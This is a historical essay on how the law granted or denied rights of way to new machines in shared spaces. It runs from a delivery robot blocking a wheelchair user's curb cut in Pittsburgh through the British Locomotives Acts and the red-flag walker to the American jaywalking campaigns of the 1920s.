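# How new machines have been granted or denied rights of way in shared public spaces

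## What a right of way is, and who had it before the new machines

A right of way, or priority, is the legal or customary claim to go first when two users of a space would otherwise collide. Drivers rely on it at junctions, walkers at crosswalks and pilots in the air. Most of its rules developed among people, animals and carts, and people have had to decide how far those rules apply to each machine that has since entered a road, a sidewalk or the air. Lawyers also use "right of way" to mean the right to cross a piece of land. That right is better called access, since a traveller can have it and still have to wait for everyone else.

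On 21 October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue, a four-lane street through the University of Pittsburgh. A knee-high Starship Technologies delivery robot stood on the far side. Pittsburgh City Paper reported that it had stopped in the middle of the curb cut, the gap in a raised curb that makes a level passage from street to sidewalk. Ackerman assumed it would move before she got there, but it did not. *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021) includes her description of the robot sitting about three inches from the edge while the walk signal ran out. She could go back across four lanes or climb the curb beside the curb cut, where her chair might get stuck halfway. Only afterwards did she think of a second curb cut around the corner. She climbed the curb, with a painful jolt. By her account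 in CityLab (2019), the traffic light had already turned green while she was still in the street.

The incident raises three questions. The first is access, or whether the robot had permission to be on that corner. The university was hosting Starship's tests, but Pennsylvania had no statute that dealt with such robots by name until it passed one in October 2020. The second is priority, or whether a robot waiting to cross should make way for a wheelchair user coming off the crosswalk. The third is authority to direct, or who had the power to order another user of the space to stop, move or leave. Ackerman had no such power over the robot, and she knew that sitting in front of it would not move it. She posted a thread on Twitter instead, and the university paused the tests, as The Pitt News reported in *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). According to CBS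 News' *Food Delivery Robot Resumes Testing On Pitt Campus*, the tests resumed after Starship changed the robots' mapped routes to leave extra space at crosswalks. Because the remedy was a change to the company's own map, the company could also undo it.

Access, priority and the authority to direct others do not always go together in ordinary traffic. Carriage drivers in Massachusetts in the 1880s had access to street railway tracks but not priority on them. They could drive along the rails but had to get off when the company needed the track, according to *The Road and the Roadside* (Potter, 1886), a legal guide. An ambulance with its siren on has priority over nearly everyone, but its crew cannot arrest a driver who refuses to pull over. A police officer standing in a junction has authority to direct traffic without travelling anywhere, and that authority can extend even to emergency vehicles.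 *Keeping Order* (Clapton, 2004), a history of early motor regulation in the Australian state of Victoria, records that Melbourne police issued a summons over the "furious" driving of a fire cart in September 1903.

Priority can also fail when no one is there to enforce it. A fire truck on an active call clearly has priority over a delivery robot, but in Hollywood in September 2025 someone recorded a robot blocking the path of one, according to The Star's *A delivery robot collided with a disabled man on LA street* (2025).

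### The public highway

English common law, which American courts inherited, settled access long before it developed many rules about priority. The UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v McCafferty and others (Appellants)* (2026) sets out the doctrine of access at length. In 2022, six protesters chained or glued themselves outside a dairy near Droitwich and kept vehicles from entering or leaving for about four hours. Prosecutors charged them with obstructing a right of the public at large. The court held that no such right existed there because the dairy stood on a private road and not a highway. A highway is a defined route over which everyone may pass. In 1888, a judge described the public's right as one "freely and at their will to pass and repass without let or hindrance".

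Much of the judgment depends on the difference between a right and a licence. Other people have a duty not to interfere with a right, whereas a licence only makes lawful what would otherwise be a trespass, and the landowner can normally revoke it. Years of open public use can turn a path into a highway (twenty years under the present English statute), so landowners have long taken precautions. One was to shut the path for a day each year to show that the public walked there only by permission.

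A right of way is primarily a right to travel. In *Hickman v Maisey* (1900), the court held that a man had trespassed by pacing up and down 15 yards of road for an hour and a half while taking notes on racehorse trials on the neighbouring land. It would have excused a traveller who stopped to rest or sketch. A century later the House of Lords relaxed this rule by three votes to two. The public could now use the highway for any reasonable purpose, including peaceful assembly, as long as it did not unreasonably impede what Lord Irvine called "the primary right of the public to pass and repass", as quoted in The Lawyer's *Law Lords back public gatherings*. Blocking that passage is a public nuisance, and since the sixteenth century anyone who suffers more from the blockage than the general public has also been able to sue.

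None of this limits a traveller to a particular kind of vehicle. The Michigan Supreme Court addressed that question in *Macomber v. Nichols* (1876). Macomber was moving a steam threshing engine along a road near Battle Creek when it frightened Nichols's horse, and Nichols was hurt. The trial judge told the jury that anyone who puts an unusual vehicle on the highway, of a kind likely to frighten an ordinarily gentle horse, must pay for any resulting damage. Chief Justice Cooley reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial. He reasoned that an injury alone did not prove a wrong; someone must have been careless. Horses had been the usual means of travel, but long use gave their owners no superior claim, and a highway meant for general benefit had to admit new methods as they appeared. Cooley thought it as reasonable to call the horse a public nuisance for shying as to call the engine one for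 scaring it. Only a legislature could give either one exclusive privileges. Michigan judges were still quoting Cooley in 1922, in *Grand Rapids, Grand Haven & Muskegon Railway Co. v. Stevens*.

Before American cities gave the roadway over to cars in the 1920s, everyone had an equal claim to the street, but nobody was entitled to exercise it "to the detriment of others' rights", according to Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*. Cooley pointed out that almost any proper use of a road will sometimes get in another person's way, so the test had to be whether the use was reasonable. Not every judge gave cars the same standing as people. In 1923 a New York traffic judge said driving a car was a privilege that the state granted and could limit or withdraw entirely. On that view, drivers had a right to use the highway but only a licence to use a car on it.

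### Custom on the roadway, and the strip beside it

Equal rights did little to settle who should give way when two carts met on a narrow bridge, so travellers mostly relied on habit. The Charleston County Public Library's *The Road Paradox* reports that a local historian found no rule of the road in the seventeenth- and eighteenth-century records of Charleston, South Carolina, only a ban on going through town "faster than a moderate trot or pace". *Why do some countries drive on the left side of the road* says that until the 1700s, when traffic was light, local custom often determined which side travellers kept to. Britain then made keeping left the rule through measures in 1773 and 1835. According to Clapton, street traffic rarely moved faster than a walk until the 1880s. That left travellers time to nod or shout to each other, so informal customs could work.

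Potter's guide shows how the rules on rights of way worked together in one American state just before bicycles and cars became common. Potter thought having a well-understood rule mattered more than what the rule was.

| Who meets | What each did | What the rule rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles head on | Each kept right of the middle of the travelled road | Statute |
| A faster vehicle behind a slower one | The faster passed on the left; the slower made room if it could | Statute |
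| Two vehicles at a junction | Each took reasonable care | Common law |
| A light vehicle and a heavy load | The light one usually gave up more than half the road | Courtesy |
| A rider and a wagon | The rider gave way | "Immemorial usage" |
| A walker and a team of horses | Each looked out for the other; the walker yielded as far as was reasonable | Common law |

Travelers customarily made way for heavy loads, so many wagon drivers had come to think the law gave them the whole road. Potter told them that the statute gave them half of it, like anyone else. Riders also yielded to vehicles by custom, though a Pennsylvania court had gone further and denied any remedy to a rider who could have turned aside for a vehicle but refused and was hurt.

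The keep-right rule did not bind walkers. They could use the carriageway if they liked, although an English chief justice advised that a walker "had better not, especially at night". The more danger a person brought onto the road, the more care they owed others. On a crowded street, a man carrying iron bars had to be more careful than one with an umbrella, who had to be more careful than a man with empty hands. By the same reasoning, the driver of a loaded wagon owed far more care than any of them. A raised footpath at the side of the road spared walkers most encounters with traffic, and Britain's Highway Act of 1835 made it an offence to ride or drive on a footpath set apart for people on foot.

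Vehicles had to stay off the sidewalk, but walkers kept their right to use the road. Potter thought city people should use the sidewalk where there was one, but could step into the carriageway if merchandise blocked it. Wheelchair users were accommodated late. Bennett and colleagues note that it took the disability rights movement to win American legislation requiring sidewalks wide enough for wheelchairs, and a person in a power chair cannot simply step down into the road when something blocks the sidewalk. Intrusions on the sidewalk bother people on foot too. John Roberts, a Chicago resident whom MyJoyOnline quoted in June 2026, had liked the delivery robots until his family had to dodge one on "the one strip reserved for walking".

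### What gives a priority rule its force

Statute is the most visible source of right-of-way rules. In 1804 Maryland's legislature told drivers on a new turnpike to keep to the right except when passing a slower carriage; the text survives in the Maryland State Archives. But even a statutory rule had exceptions. A driver on the correct side who saw a horse bolting towards him had a duty to cross to the wrong side if that would prevent a crash.

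Courts decide who pays after an accident. In Massachusetts the law presumed that whoever was breaking an established rule of travel was at fault, unless that person could show otherwise. Where no rule existed, a court could create one through its verdict. In August 1901 a car belonging to the Dunlop tyre company drove on at about eight miles an hour while horses were crossing a road near a Melbourne racecourse. A colt bolted into the car, broke a leg and had to be destroyed. When the owner sued, Chief Justice Madden, who admitted knowing little about cars, asked for a demonstration in the street outside the court. Dunlop's managers showed how quickly their car could stop. This lost them the case, because the court held that a driver who could stop at any moment, and saw a frightened horse, should have stopped. The owner got £250 of the £499 he had claimed. Victoria had no motor-car statute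 until 1909, but after the ruling a motorist who drove on through crossing horses could expect to pay damages for any harm that resulted.

Police enforcement is quicker but much less even-handed. A London omnibus driver, Henry George Allendale, got a month's hard labour in April 1903 for "furiously" overtaking a rival bus at ten miles an hour or more, when city traffic averaged six to eight. It was his second offence. A member of Parliament asked twice whether the authorities were treating motorists the same way, and got no answer. Clapton attributes much of the difference to class, since motorists could afford to fight a charge. Speed mattered too. "They simply smile at us as they rattle by," complained a Melbourne constable in 1904, who had the authority to stop cars but could not catch them.

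How much the other three matter depends on habit. American cities began painting crosswalk lines in 1915, and most pedestrians ignored them. One safety expert reported that when police in Kansas City tried to keep people out of the roadway, they told the officers to stand aside, and some women used their parasols on them. The police relaxed enforcement. One expert's anecdote is weak evidence for a whole country, but Norton finds the same attitude among judges, juries and newspapers, and a rule is hard to enforce when the police, juries and the public all think it unfair.

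It also matters which level of government writes the rule, because a higher level can bar a lower one from making its own rules on a matter. This is called preemption. If a state sets the minimum age for a driving licence at 16 and bars towns from choosing another, a town's vote for 18 has no effect. Preemption can also mean that a complaint is referred to officials who have no power to act on it. When Pennsylvania's legislators held a hearing on delivery robots in 2020, one of them raised what had happened to Ackerman and was told that the state hoped municipalities would ask for adequate plans to keep accessible routes clear. Bennett and colleagues object that the municipalities would have had no power to override state policy.

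The machines that came into this system are listed here by the year of an early law or regulation that dealt with each:

- 1861: steam engines on common roads, in Britain
- 1888: bicycles, in Britain
- 1896: motor cars, in Britain, as "light locomotives"
- 1911: aircraft, in Britain
- 2011: driverless cars, in Nevada
- 2016: small commercial drones, in US federal rules
- 2017: delivery robots, in Virginia

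## Entry on conditions: steam engines, bicycles and the first cars among horses

Steam coaches carried paying passengers through London a generation before Parliament wrote a law for them. In one month of 1836, a coach built by the engineer Walter Hancock carried 2,980 passengers on 158 trips between the City and Paddington or Islington, according to John Agnew's *Steam engines on UK roads, 1862–1865* (2020). Steam coaches had the same access to the highway as any cart, but they still met hostility. In 1833 a court convicted an omnibus driver of driving into Hancock's carriage and wantonly damaging it. Turnpike trustees ran many main roads and paid for them out of tolls. In 1877 a member of Parliament told the Commons that trustees near Glasgow had raised the tolls on a steam coach some forty years before and, when that failed, covered the road with broken stone. According to his account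 in Hansard, the wheels shattered daily until the boiler blew out and killed the passengers.

By 1860 the steam coaches had gone, and most of the steam vehicles left on the roads were traction engines. These heavy machines hauled loads and ploughed fields, and their owners wanted to drive them from farm to farm. Parliament allowed this, under conditions that it changed three times in the next 35 years.

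| Act | Speed limit in mph (country / town) | Minimum crew | Person walking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 10 / 5 | Two | None |
| 1865 | 4 / 2 | Three | At least 60 yards ahead, with a red flag |
| 1878 (England) | 4 / 2 | Three | At least 20 yards ahead, no flag |
| 1896 (vehicles under three tons) | 14, or less by regulation | One | None |

### Roads closed by day

The *Locomotive Act 1861* set seemingly generous terms for drivers, but it also let a Secretary of State ban locomotives from the roads without asking Parliament. A driver who broke the speed limit risked a fine of up to £5, or £10 if he owned the engine, and nobody had to walk in front. Under section 5, the Secretary of State could ban any kind of locomotive from every highway in the country, or all locomotives from a single district, if he thought them dangerous or merely "inconvenient to the Public". He only had to publish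 his order in the *London Gazette*, the government's official newspaper.

Access therefore depended on the neighbours. According to Hansard, Sir George Grey, the Home Secretary, explained the procedure to the Commons in April 1865. When inhabitants complained and local magistrates backed them, Grey sent the complaint to the county's chief constable to check the facts. If the chief constable confirmed them, Grey issued an order. In February, he had told a delegation opposed to the orders that the Act left him no alternative.

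Grey said he had never banned engines from a district completely. His orders generally confined them to the night, from ten or eleven in the evening until six or seven in the morning. For a farmer this could be nearly as bad as a full ban, since a ploughing engine could not go by road from one field to the next in daylight. Lord Kinnaird, who owned two engines and had farms five miles apart, told the Lords how hard it was to get a machine into a field in the dark. He said he would have to give up his engines if the restriction reached him, though he farmed in Scotland, where no order ever applied. Hansard records that the Earl of Hardwicke, who brought the 1865 bill to the Lords, claimed the orders had almost entirely stopped steam haulage. But he was promoting the bill, and Grey's description of limited hours in "several cases" suggests a less drastic effect.

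Some orders also had little local support. According to Agnew, a minority obtained the ban at Eastry in Kent and in at least one other district. The *Leeds Mercury* reported doubts that a chief constable who had objected strongly to the engines had ever seen one.

### Meeting an engine under the 1865 Act

The Locomotives Act of 1865 replaced the Home Secretary's discretion with fixed rules. Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore* reprints most of them, and they make more sense when read as instructions for an engine meeting a horse on a country lane.

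An engine travels at four miles an hour with a crew of three, one of whom walks at least 60 yards ahead carrying a red flag. He warns any rider he meets that an engine is coming, helps the horse past, and signals to the driver if the engine needs to stop, which the driver must do "instantly". The driver may not sound his whistle for any purpose, and while the horse is in sight he may not open the cylinder taps, which let out steam. Parliament treated the noise of the whistle, a safety device on railways, as part of the danger on roads and gave the job of warning to a man on foot.

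A horse trotting at 8 mph and an engine moving towards it at 4 mph approach each other at 12 mph, or about 5.9 yards a second, so 60 yards gave the rider roughly ten seconds between passing the walker and meeting the engine. If the driver stopped as soon as the horse reached the walker, the rider had about fifteen seconds. On a straight road he would have seen the flag sooner, so the distance mattered most at bends.

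The Commons debated this distance at length. One member, Fellowes, wanted 100 yards, which would have raised the ten seconds to seventeen. Another said that a carriage driven fast down a narrow lane could reach the engine before anyone could prevent an accident. Sir William Miles replied that the driver would often be unable to see a man 100 yards ahead, and Sir John Shelley thought that such a man might as well be in the next parish. The House agreed with Shelley and voted by 90 to 32 to change "not less than sixty yards" to "not more". One member said the walker would now need a string round his wrist to keep him from straying too far. In the Lords, the Earl of Carnarvon raised the larger problem that a man five yards ahead would also satisfy the rule. The wording was back to "not less" by the time the bill became law.

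The walker could stop an engine, and so could anyone with a horse or a horse-drawn carriage, by raising a hand. This gave every horse on the road priority over the engine. It also gave ordinary travellers an authority to direct that people usually associate with the police, and that Emily Ackerman lacked in Pittsburgh. But the rule gave no such power to someone on foot without a horse, however frightened they were.

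Parliament did not settle who should back up when an engine met a horse team in a lane too narrow for both. The bill allowed engines nine feet wide, and Fellowes said that some lanes were only twelve or fourteen feet wide. He proposed to keep engines off roads narrower than twenty feet. Sir William Miles answered that this would shut them out of Devon and Somerset. When another member remarked that engines could back up and horse teams could not, J. W. Henley suggested that the bill should make this the engines' duty. A third member asked how an engine could back up with four or five trucks behind it. Acton Ayrton thought country carters could sort it out as Londoners did, by squabbling until someone moved. Sir Rainald Knightley replied that in London there was always a policeman about. The House rejected the width limit and did not adopt the backing rule. Under the Act, drivers had to give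 other traffic as much room as they could, but who should back up was left to custom.

### Who wanted the red flag?

The flag gave the Act its nickname and most of its bad reputation. Marsden writes in *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* that the Act followed intense lobbying by railways and the operators of horse-drawn carriages. On this reading, established businesses used the law to hold back a rival. According to Agnew, however, people who wanted to use engines campaigned against the daytime bans, and the resulting law included the flag as one of its precautions.

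The debates fit Agnew's history much better. The bill's defenders talked mostly about farmers, while its opponents attacked it as too lenient. Greenwood, who thought locomotives useless as well as destructive, asked the Commons to reject the bill at its third reading because it would let them onto every kind of road "without restriction", as Hansard reports. Carnarvon complained that it removed some of the most valuable safeguards in the old law. These men should have welcomed a bill meant to cripple engines. The engine builder Thomas Aveling published a 32-page guide to the new rules for owners and drivers. Railways came up in the debates mainly as a comparison, because horses seemed to get used to trains.

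None of this rules out private lobbying, and the engines' supporters did give up a lot, since the speed limit in the country fell from ten miles an hour to four. The engines' opponents may have added the flag. No one mentioned one in the Commons committee debate in April or the Lords debate on the second reading, and Carnarvon described the man in front as signalling with his hand. The flag was therefore probably a late addition, perhaps by the select committee to which the Lords sent the bill in June. Both Carnarvon and Viscount Melville, another critic of the bill, sat on that committee. The story of jealous rivals seems truer of the 1830s, when turnpike trustees stood to lose tolls and could obstruct engines by spreading stones on the road.

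### The flag goes and the local orders stay

The new Act took the power to restrict engines away from the Home Secretary but gave a version of it to town authorities, so the campaigners did not end the bans altogether. Within five months Bury St Edmunds, Cambridge, Dover, London and Stoke-upon-Trent had new local orders, according to Agnew. One of the five allowed engines to move only between three and eight in the morning. The others let them travel at night and stopped them at six, seven or nine. In June 1868 a Hampshire newspaper reported a summer ban from seven in the morning until eight in the evening. An engine that met every national condition could still be barred from a particular street for most of the day.

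By 1877 some members of Parliament had turned against the flag. Colonel Chaplin, who introduced a bill to replace the locomotive laws, called it a useless precaution and cited evidence given to a select committee that it frightened horses. Another member said that it had often become just a coloured rag on a little stick. Chaplin's bill would have replaced the flag with a red band round the walker's hat, bearing the word "Locomotive" in white letters. A critic told the House that this proposal was "mere playing".

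Chaplin also relied on an 1873 committee, which had found that even hostile witnesses admitted horses soon got used to engines. An opponent of his bill noted that twelve of the fifteen witnesses had an interest in making or promoting engines. That is a reason for caution, but the hostile witnesses' admission is harder to dismiss.

In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag requirement in England and let the man walking ahead come as close as 20 yards to the engine. At the speeds used above, a horse that passed him would meet the engine in about three and a half seconds. He no longer had to warn riders or signal to the driver, only to help horses past "in case of need". Some counties kept the flag through byelaws that exceeded their powers. West Sussex wanted a second man with a flag behind the engine.

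### Bicycles enter as carriages

Chaplin told the Commons in 1877 that he thought bicycles more dangerous than locomotives. Yet the law did not require anyone to walk in front of a bicycle, as it did with a locomotive. The courts and Parliament admitted bicycles to the roads by placing them in a class of vehicle that the law already recognised.

In the leading case, *Taylor v Goodwin* (1879), a cyclist was prosecuted under the Highway Act of 1835, which punished anyone who rode or drove a horse or carriage "furiously". He argued that his bicycle was neither a horse nor a carriage. The judges held that it was a carriage. They reasoned that Parliament could not have had bicycles in mind in 1835, but had meant to stop people from endangering others by travelling too fast, which a cyclist could do as well as the driver of a gig. A year later, however, the court held in *Williams v Ellis* that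 a bicycle was not a carriage for the purpose of a turnpike toll.

The Local Government Act of 1888 made this the general rule by declaring bicycles, tricycles and similar machines to be carriages under the highway laws. It also repealed local authorities' powers to make their own byelaws about them, an early example of preemption in favour of a new machine. In return, cyclists had to carry a lamp at night and give an audible warning, by bell, whistle or otherwise, before overtaking a horse, a carriage or a person on the carriageway. Parliament had forbidden engine drivers to whistle at all, but a bell frightened horses less than a steam whistle did, and a bicycle coming up from behind was dangerous because nobody heard it.

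A machine classed as a carriage could use the roadway on the same terms as other carriages, and its user had the same duties, including keeping off roadside footpaths.

### Walter Arnold's locomotive

The first motorists in Britain were treated less favourably. In October 1895 the police superintendent at Farnham stopped a small petrol car belonging to John Henry Knight and asked whether it was a steam engine. Knight said it was not, but the magistrates still fined him and his driver for using a locomotive without a licence. The locomotive laws covered any vehicle that moved by steam or "any other than Animal Power", which included petrol cars.

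Walter Arnold's case three months later is better known. Arnold owned traction engines in Kent and dealt in German Benz cars. At about three o'clock on 20 January 1896, Constable Heard was looking out of the window of his cottage in Paddock Wood when he saw a horseless carriage go by with two people on it, according to a newspaper account reprinted in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. He estimated its speed at about eight miles an hour. In Motor Sport's version, which draws on a report of the case, Heard caught up half an hour later and held up his hand, and the car stopped. Popular retellings put Heard on a bicycle, a guess for which Snopes' *Walter Arnold, January 1896* found no source.

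Arnold faced four summonses: for having too few people in charge of the vehicle and nobody walking ahead, for not displaying the owner's name and address, for exceeding two miles an hour (he was driving at about four times that speed), and for having no licence from the county. His lawyer argued that the Act was older than this kind of vehicle and could not apply to it, and that the Local Government Board, the department responsible, had admitted as much. The magistrates rejected this, saying it was not for them "to inquire into future legislation", according to a newspaper of the time quoted in IET's *the not quite so fast and the furious*. They fined Arnold five shillings plus just over £2 in costs on the first count, and one shilling plus nine shillings in costs on each of the others.

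The fines were small, and the magistrates seem to have regarded the law as on its way out, but they still applied it. The *Taylor* judges had asked what danger Parliament wanted to prevent, and found that the old words covered a bicycle. The same question might have helped Arnold, since a light car with two seats was very different from an engine of up to fourteen tons. But the words "any other than Animal Power" left the magistrates little room to exempt his car. In Glasgow that month, another court applied a daytime ban written with traction engines in mind to a car, fining the dealer George Johnston half a crown for driving through streets closed to locomotives between nine and five. In May a London magistrate fined Walter Bersey 40 shillings over an electric carriage, according to Grace's Guide's *The Autocar 1896/05/30*.

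Neither Mental Floss nor IET mentions the change of 1878, and both say the red flag requirement lasted until 1896. Arnold's offence was having nobody walking in front of him. More than seventeen years earlier, English law had stopped requiring that person to carry a flag.

### A carriage at fourteen miles an hour

Parliament changed the classification in August 1896 with the Locomotives on Highways Act, which freed some vehicles from the earlier locomotive laws and declared them to be carriages, as the Act of 1888 had declared bicycles to be. To qualify, a vehicle had to weigh less than three tons empty, draw no more than one other vehicle, and give off no smoke or visible vapour except by accident. *The Motor Laws as They Exist*, a chapter of the 1902 handbook *Motors and Motor-Driving*, prints both the Act and the regulations made under it.

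Later accounts disagree about whether the new speed limit was 14 or 12 mph. The Act set a maximum of 14 but let the Local Government Board set a lower limit. On 9 November, five days before the Act came into force, the Board set the limit at 12, with 8 for cars of between one and a half and two tons, 5 for anything heavier and 6 for a car towing another vehicle. In July several members had asked for 10. Hansard records that Michael Flavin, who sat for a Kerry constituency, had suggested splitting the difference between 10 and 14, which gives the same limit of 12 that the Board later set.

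The rule for carriages banned "furious driving" but set no numerical speed limit. The member who proposed the limit for cars explained that policemen judged furious driving largely by how hard the horse was working. A fast horse could do twelve miles an hour without attracting attention, while a slow one whipped up to ten looked furious. A car showed no such effort at any speed, so policemen could not judge it in the same way.

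The requirement for a walking attendant also ended. Employing three people had been a modest expense for a traction engine, which according to the Earl of Caithness could pull forty tons and replace a team of thirty or forty horses. For a car with two seats, the rule was close to a prohibition, because the third person had to walk and the car could go no faster than he did. Regulators have since brought back the attendant as a safety driver or remote operator, and aircraft that broadcast their position warn others much as the walker did.

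The power to stop the machine survived in a narrower form. Under the Board's regulations, a motorist had to stop for a constable who asked or raised a hand, and for anyone in charge of a restive horse, and stay stopped for as long as was reasonably necessary. The 1865 Act had not required the horse to be restive. Motorists also had to carry a bell or similar device and sound it when needed, so the law now treated noise as helpful. The old rules applied to heavier engines for much longer. In 1916, Commercial Motor's series *The Law of Locomotives* was still quoting the 1865 Act to owners of these engines.

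### Frightened horses in American law

In England, Lord Esher said in *Smith v Bailey* that Parliament had treated road engines as "dangerous machines" that would probably do harm if nobody guarded against it, according to Solicitors Journal's *Hold your horses*. American judges took a different approach, and under *Macomber v. Nichols* a person whose horse bolted had to show that the machine's driver had been careless.

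Bicycle cases soon tested this. In *Holland v. Bartch* (1889), an Indiana man complained that a cyclist had ridden up the middle of the road towards his horses at fifteen miles an hour and come within 25 feet of them. The horses took fright and he was hurt. The state's supreme court held that this was not negligence, because the cyclist was using a lawful vehicle where he had a right to be. Minnesota's court took the same view in *Thompson v. Dodge* (1894), remarking that bicycles could not be banned from the road merely because Adam and Eve had not used them in the Garden of Eden.

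Legislatures could still favour one kind of traveller over another, and they used this power both to restrict bicycles and to protect them. North Carolina barred bicycles from a turnpike near Wilmington unless the road's superintendent gave permission, and the state supreme court upheld the law in *State v. Yopp* (1887). In the same year, New York's legislature forbade local authorities to exclude cyclists from streets, parks and drives that were open to other pleasure carriages, which ended outright local bans like the one that had kept cyclists out of Central Park.

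In 1894 Vermont adopted a version of the British attendant rule, requiring the owner of a steam-propelled carriage or engine to send a person of mature age at least an eighth of a mile ahead to warn anyone with livestock. That distance, 220 yards, was nearly four times the British one, and a driver would often have lost sight of the attendant. The state repealed the law two years later.

When cars became common after 1900, several states put the duty on the motorist instead. Connecticut's law of 1901 required motorists to slow down on meeting a horse-drawn vehicle and to stop if the horse appeared frightened. Illinois passed a similar rule in 1903, and its supreme court upheld it in *Christy v. Elliott* (1905). New York's law of 1904, worded almost identically to the British regulations of 1896, required motorists to stop when anyone riding, leading or driving a restive horse raised a hand.

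Under the Illinois rule, the motorist had to judge how the horse was reacting and could be liable for the consequences of misjudging it. New York let the person holding the reins, who usually knew the animal better, decide whether to signal. But a signal worked only if the motorist saw it in time, and freeing a hand to give it was difficult once the horse had started to bolt.

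## How American cities moved pedestrians off the roadway

As horses left American cities, the rules that made motorists stop for them mattered less, and most of the people still in danger from cars were on foot. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007), a history of how drivers gained priority over walkers on most of the roadway, reports that traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, three or four times as many as in the decade before. It also reports that about three-quarters of the dead in cities were pedestrians. In 1910 Americans crossed the street wherever they liked, and drivers had to look out for them. By 1930 most people agreed, some grudgingly, that busy streets were for vehicles except at crosswalks.

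The early rules mainly restricted drivers. In 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was ten miles an hour, and local authorities often set a lower one. Indiana's limit was eight, and by 1919 it had risen only to ten. People bought cars largely because cars could sustain a higher speed than horses, so drivers who obeyed these limits in town lost much of that advantage.

Courts also favoured walkers. A Chicago judge ruled in 1913 that the streets belonged to the city, "not to the automobilists". Norton reports that Bruce Cobb, a New York magistrate, warned in 1919 that confining pedestrians to street corners might give selfish drivers "too great a sense of proprietorship in the highway". Cobb held drivers responsible even for the safety of someone who darted diagonally across a crowded street. A safety expert complained in 1923 that the average juror made the car's owner pay, whoever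 had caused the accident.

Minneapolis and Boston had rules for pedestrians by 1910 but hardly enforced them, Norton says in an interview with Hill (2025), in *Walk Don't Walk Actually Just Don't Walk*. Kansas City enforced its 1912 rule, although its police later backed down before women with parasols. In Joliet, Illinois, a judge struck down a requirement to cross at right angles or on crosswalks. Norton dates that ruling to 1921, but the case cited for it, *Benison v. Dembinsky*, is from 1926. If the later date is right, at least one American court was still protecting pedestrians' freedom to cross where they liked a year after Los Angeles had restricted it. In Chicago in 1926, a pedestrian could also legally use any part of any street at any time, according to a traffic survey for the city's Association of Commerce.

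Police had little more success with children. For a while New York officers arrested small boys for playing in busy streets, but they stopped because the arrests frightened the boys and angered their parents.

### The Cincinnati referendum

Because low speed limits were almost impossible to enforce, some people wanted cars to have built-in governors, devices that keep an engine below a set speed. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local ordinance requiring governors that would shut off a car's engine at 25 miles an hour.

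The city's motor trade ran a large, well-funded campaign against the plan and placed an advertisement in the *Cincinnati Post* the day before the vote. On 6 November voters rejected the ordinance, by seven to one according to a headline in the next morning's *Cincinnati Enquirer*. If all 42,000 petitioners had voted in favour, a seven-to-one defeat would have required 294,000 votes against, in a city of about 400,000 people including children. Many petitioners must therefore have stayed at home, been ineligible to vote or changed their minds.

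Norton thinks the Cincinnati episode did more than any other to convince the motor industry that it had to fight for a place in cities. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had warned colleagues in 1920 that bad publicity about deaths could bring almost unbearable restrictions on cars. He said the remedy was to persuade people that streets were "made for vehicles to run upon". The industry still had reason to worry in 1926, when the magazine *American City* surveyed police chiefs and found that 318 favoured compulsory governors and 161 opposed them, although the speeds they suggested averaged about 35 miles an hour.

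### Jaywalkers

"Jay" was slang for a country bumpkin, and a jaywalker was someone who did not know how to walk in a city. The *Oxford English Dictionary*'s earliest citation is from 1917, but Norton found seven earlier uses, starting in 1909. At first the word could mean a person who got in the way of other pedestrians. A Kansas City cartoon from 1911 shows hardly any cars, and its jaywalkers are wandering on the sidewalk and stopping to look at a street seller's goods.

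Drivers used the word "jaywalking" to shift blame to pedestrians, who had been calling reckless motorists "joy riders". In 1909 the *Chicago Tribune* reported chauffeurs' claim that joy riding would hurt nobody if there were less jaywalking. In 1915 New York's police commissioner wanted to apply the term to anyone who crossed in the middle of a block. The *New York Times* called it "a truly shocking name" and said that arresting people for crossing there would be silly.

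Safety campaigns then spread the word "jaywalker" to people who had never heard it. They had a precedent in factories, where new compensation laws had made employers pay for industrial accidents. Safety posters there put some of the responsibility back on workers by ridiculing "Otto Nobetter", a fool who maimed himself every week. Street campaigns ridiculed careless pedestrians in the same way. In Syracuse in December 1913, a man dressed as Santa Claus denounced them through a megaphone. In San Francisco in 1920, campaigners pulled people into mock outdoor courtrooms and lectured them in front of a crowd. At a New York parade a few years later, a slow Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown playing a jaywalker.

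During a safety week in Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1921, Boy Scouts stood on street corners and handed cards to anyone who crossed in the wrong place. They used the cards to tell pedestrians that they were jaywalking, and that cutting corners had been "permissible when traffic was horse-drawn" but was now dangerous. Campaigners in New York distributed 600,000 similar cards in 1923.

Some people resisted, including a Michigan couple who collected about fifteen of the cards by deliberately crossing everywhere except at the crosswalks. Others tried to apply the insult to drivers. A St. Louis man wrote to his newspaper in 1922 about "jay drivers", and the *Washington Post* took up the phrase the following year. The American Automobile Association (AAA) offered a $25 prize for a name for bad motorists, but the winner, "flivverboob" (a flivver was a cheap car), never caught on. Norton suggests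 that "jay driver" failed partly because no organisation as powerful as the motor industry backed it, and partly because drivers could seem selfish or cruel, but a person in charge of a fast modern machine did not look like a bumpkin.

### Blame in the newspapers

Most city newspapers in the early 1920s blamed drivers when a car killed someone. Whom people blamed affected who got priority on the street. If drivers caused the deaths, the obvious answer was to slow cars down, but if pedestrians did, a city could leave cars alone and tell people where to cross.

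George Graham, a car manufacturer, set out to change newspaper coverage of traffic accidents through the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major carmaker except Ford. The chamber gave newspapers blank forms for reporters to record the facts of each accident. Its staff used the completed forms to decide who was at fault, then sent the papers statistics to publish, along with safety advice. In 1924, before the first forms had come in, Graham told an audience that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. The Chicago Motor Club was already buying newspaper space to publish its own figures, in which it blamed the "reckless pedestrian" for almost 90 per cent of collisions between cars and people.

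By November 1924 Cobb noticed that it had become fashionable to blame 70 to 90 per cent of all accidents on jaywalking. He suspected a smoke screen, and said accident figures were "a matter of the viewpoint of the statistician". Norton searched five major newspapers and found 119 articles that used the word or a variant of it in all the years up to 1922, and 124 in 1924 alone. Safety campaigns were publicising the word at the same time, so the increase does not show how much the forms contributed.

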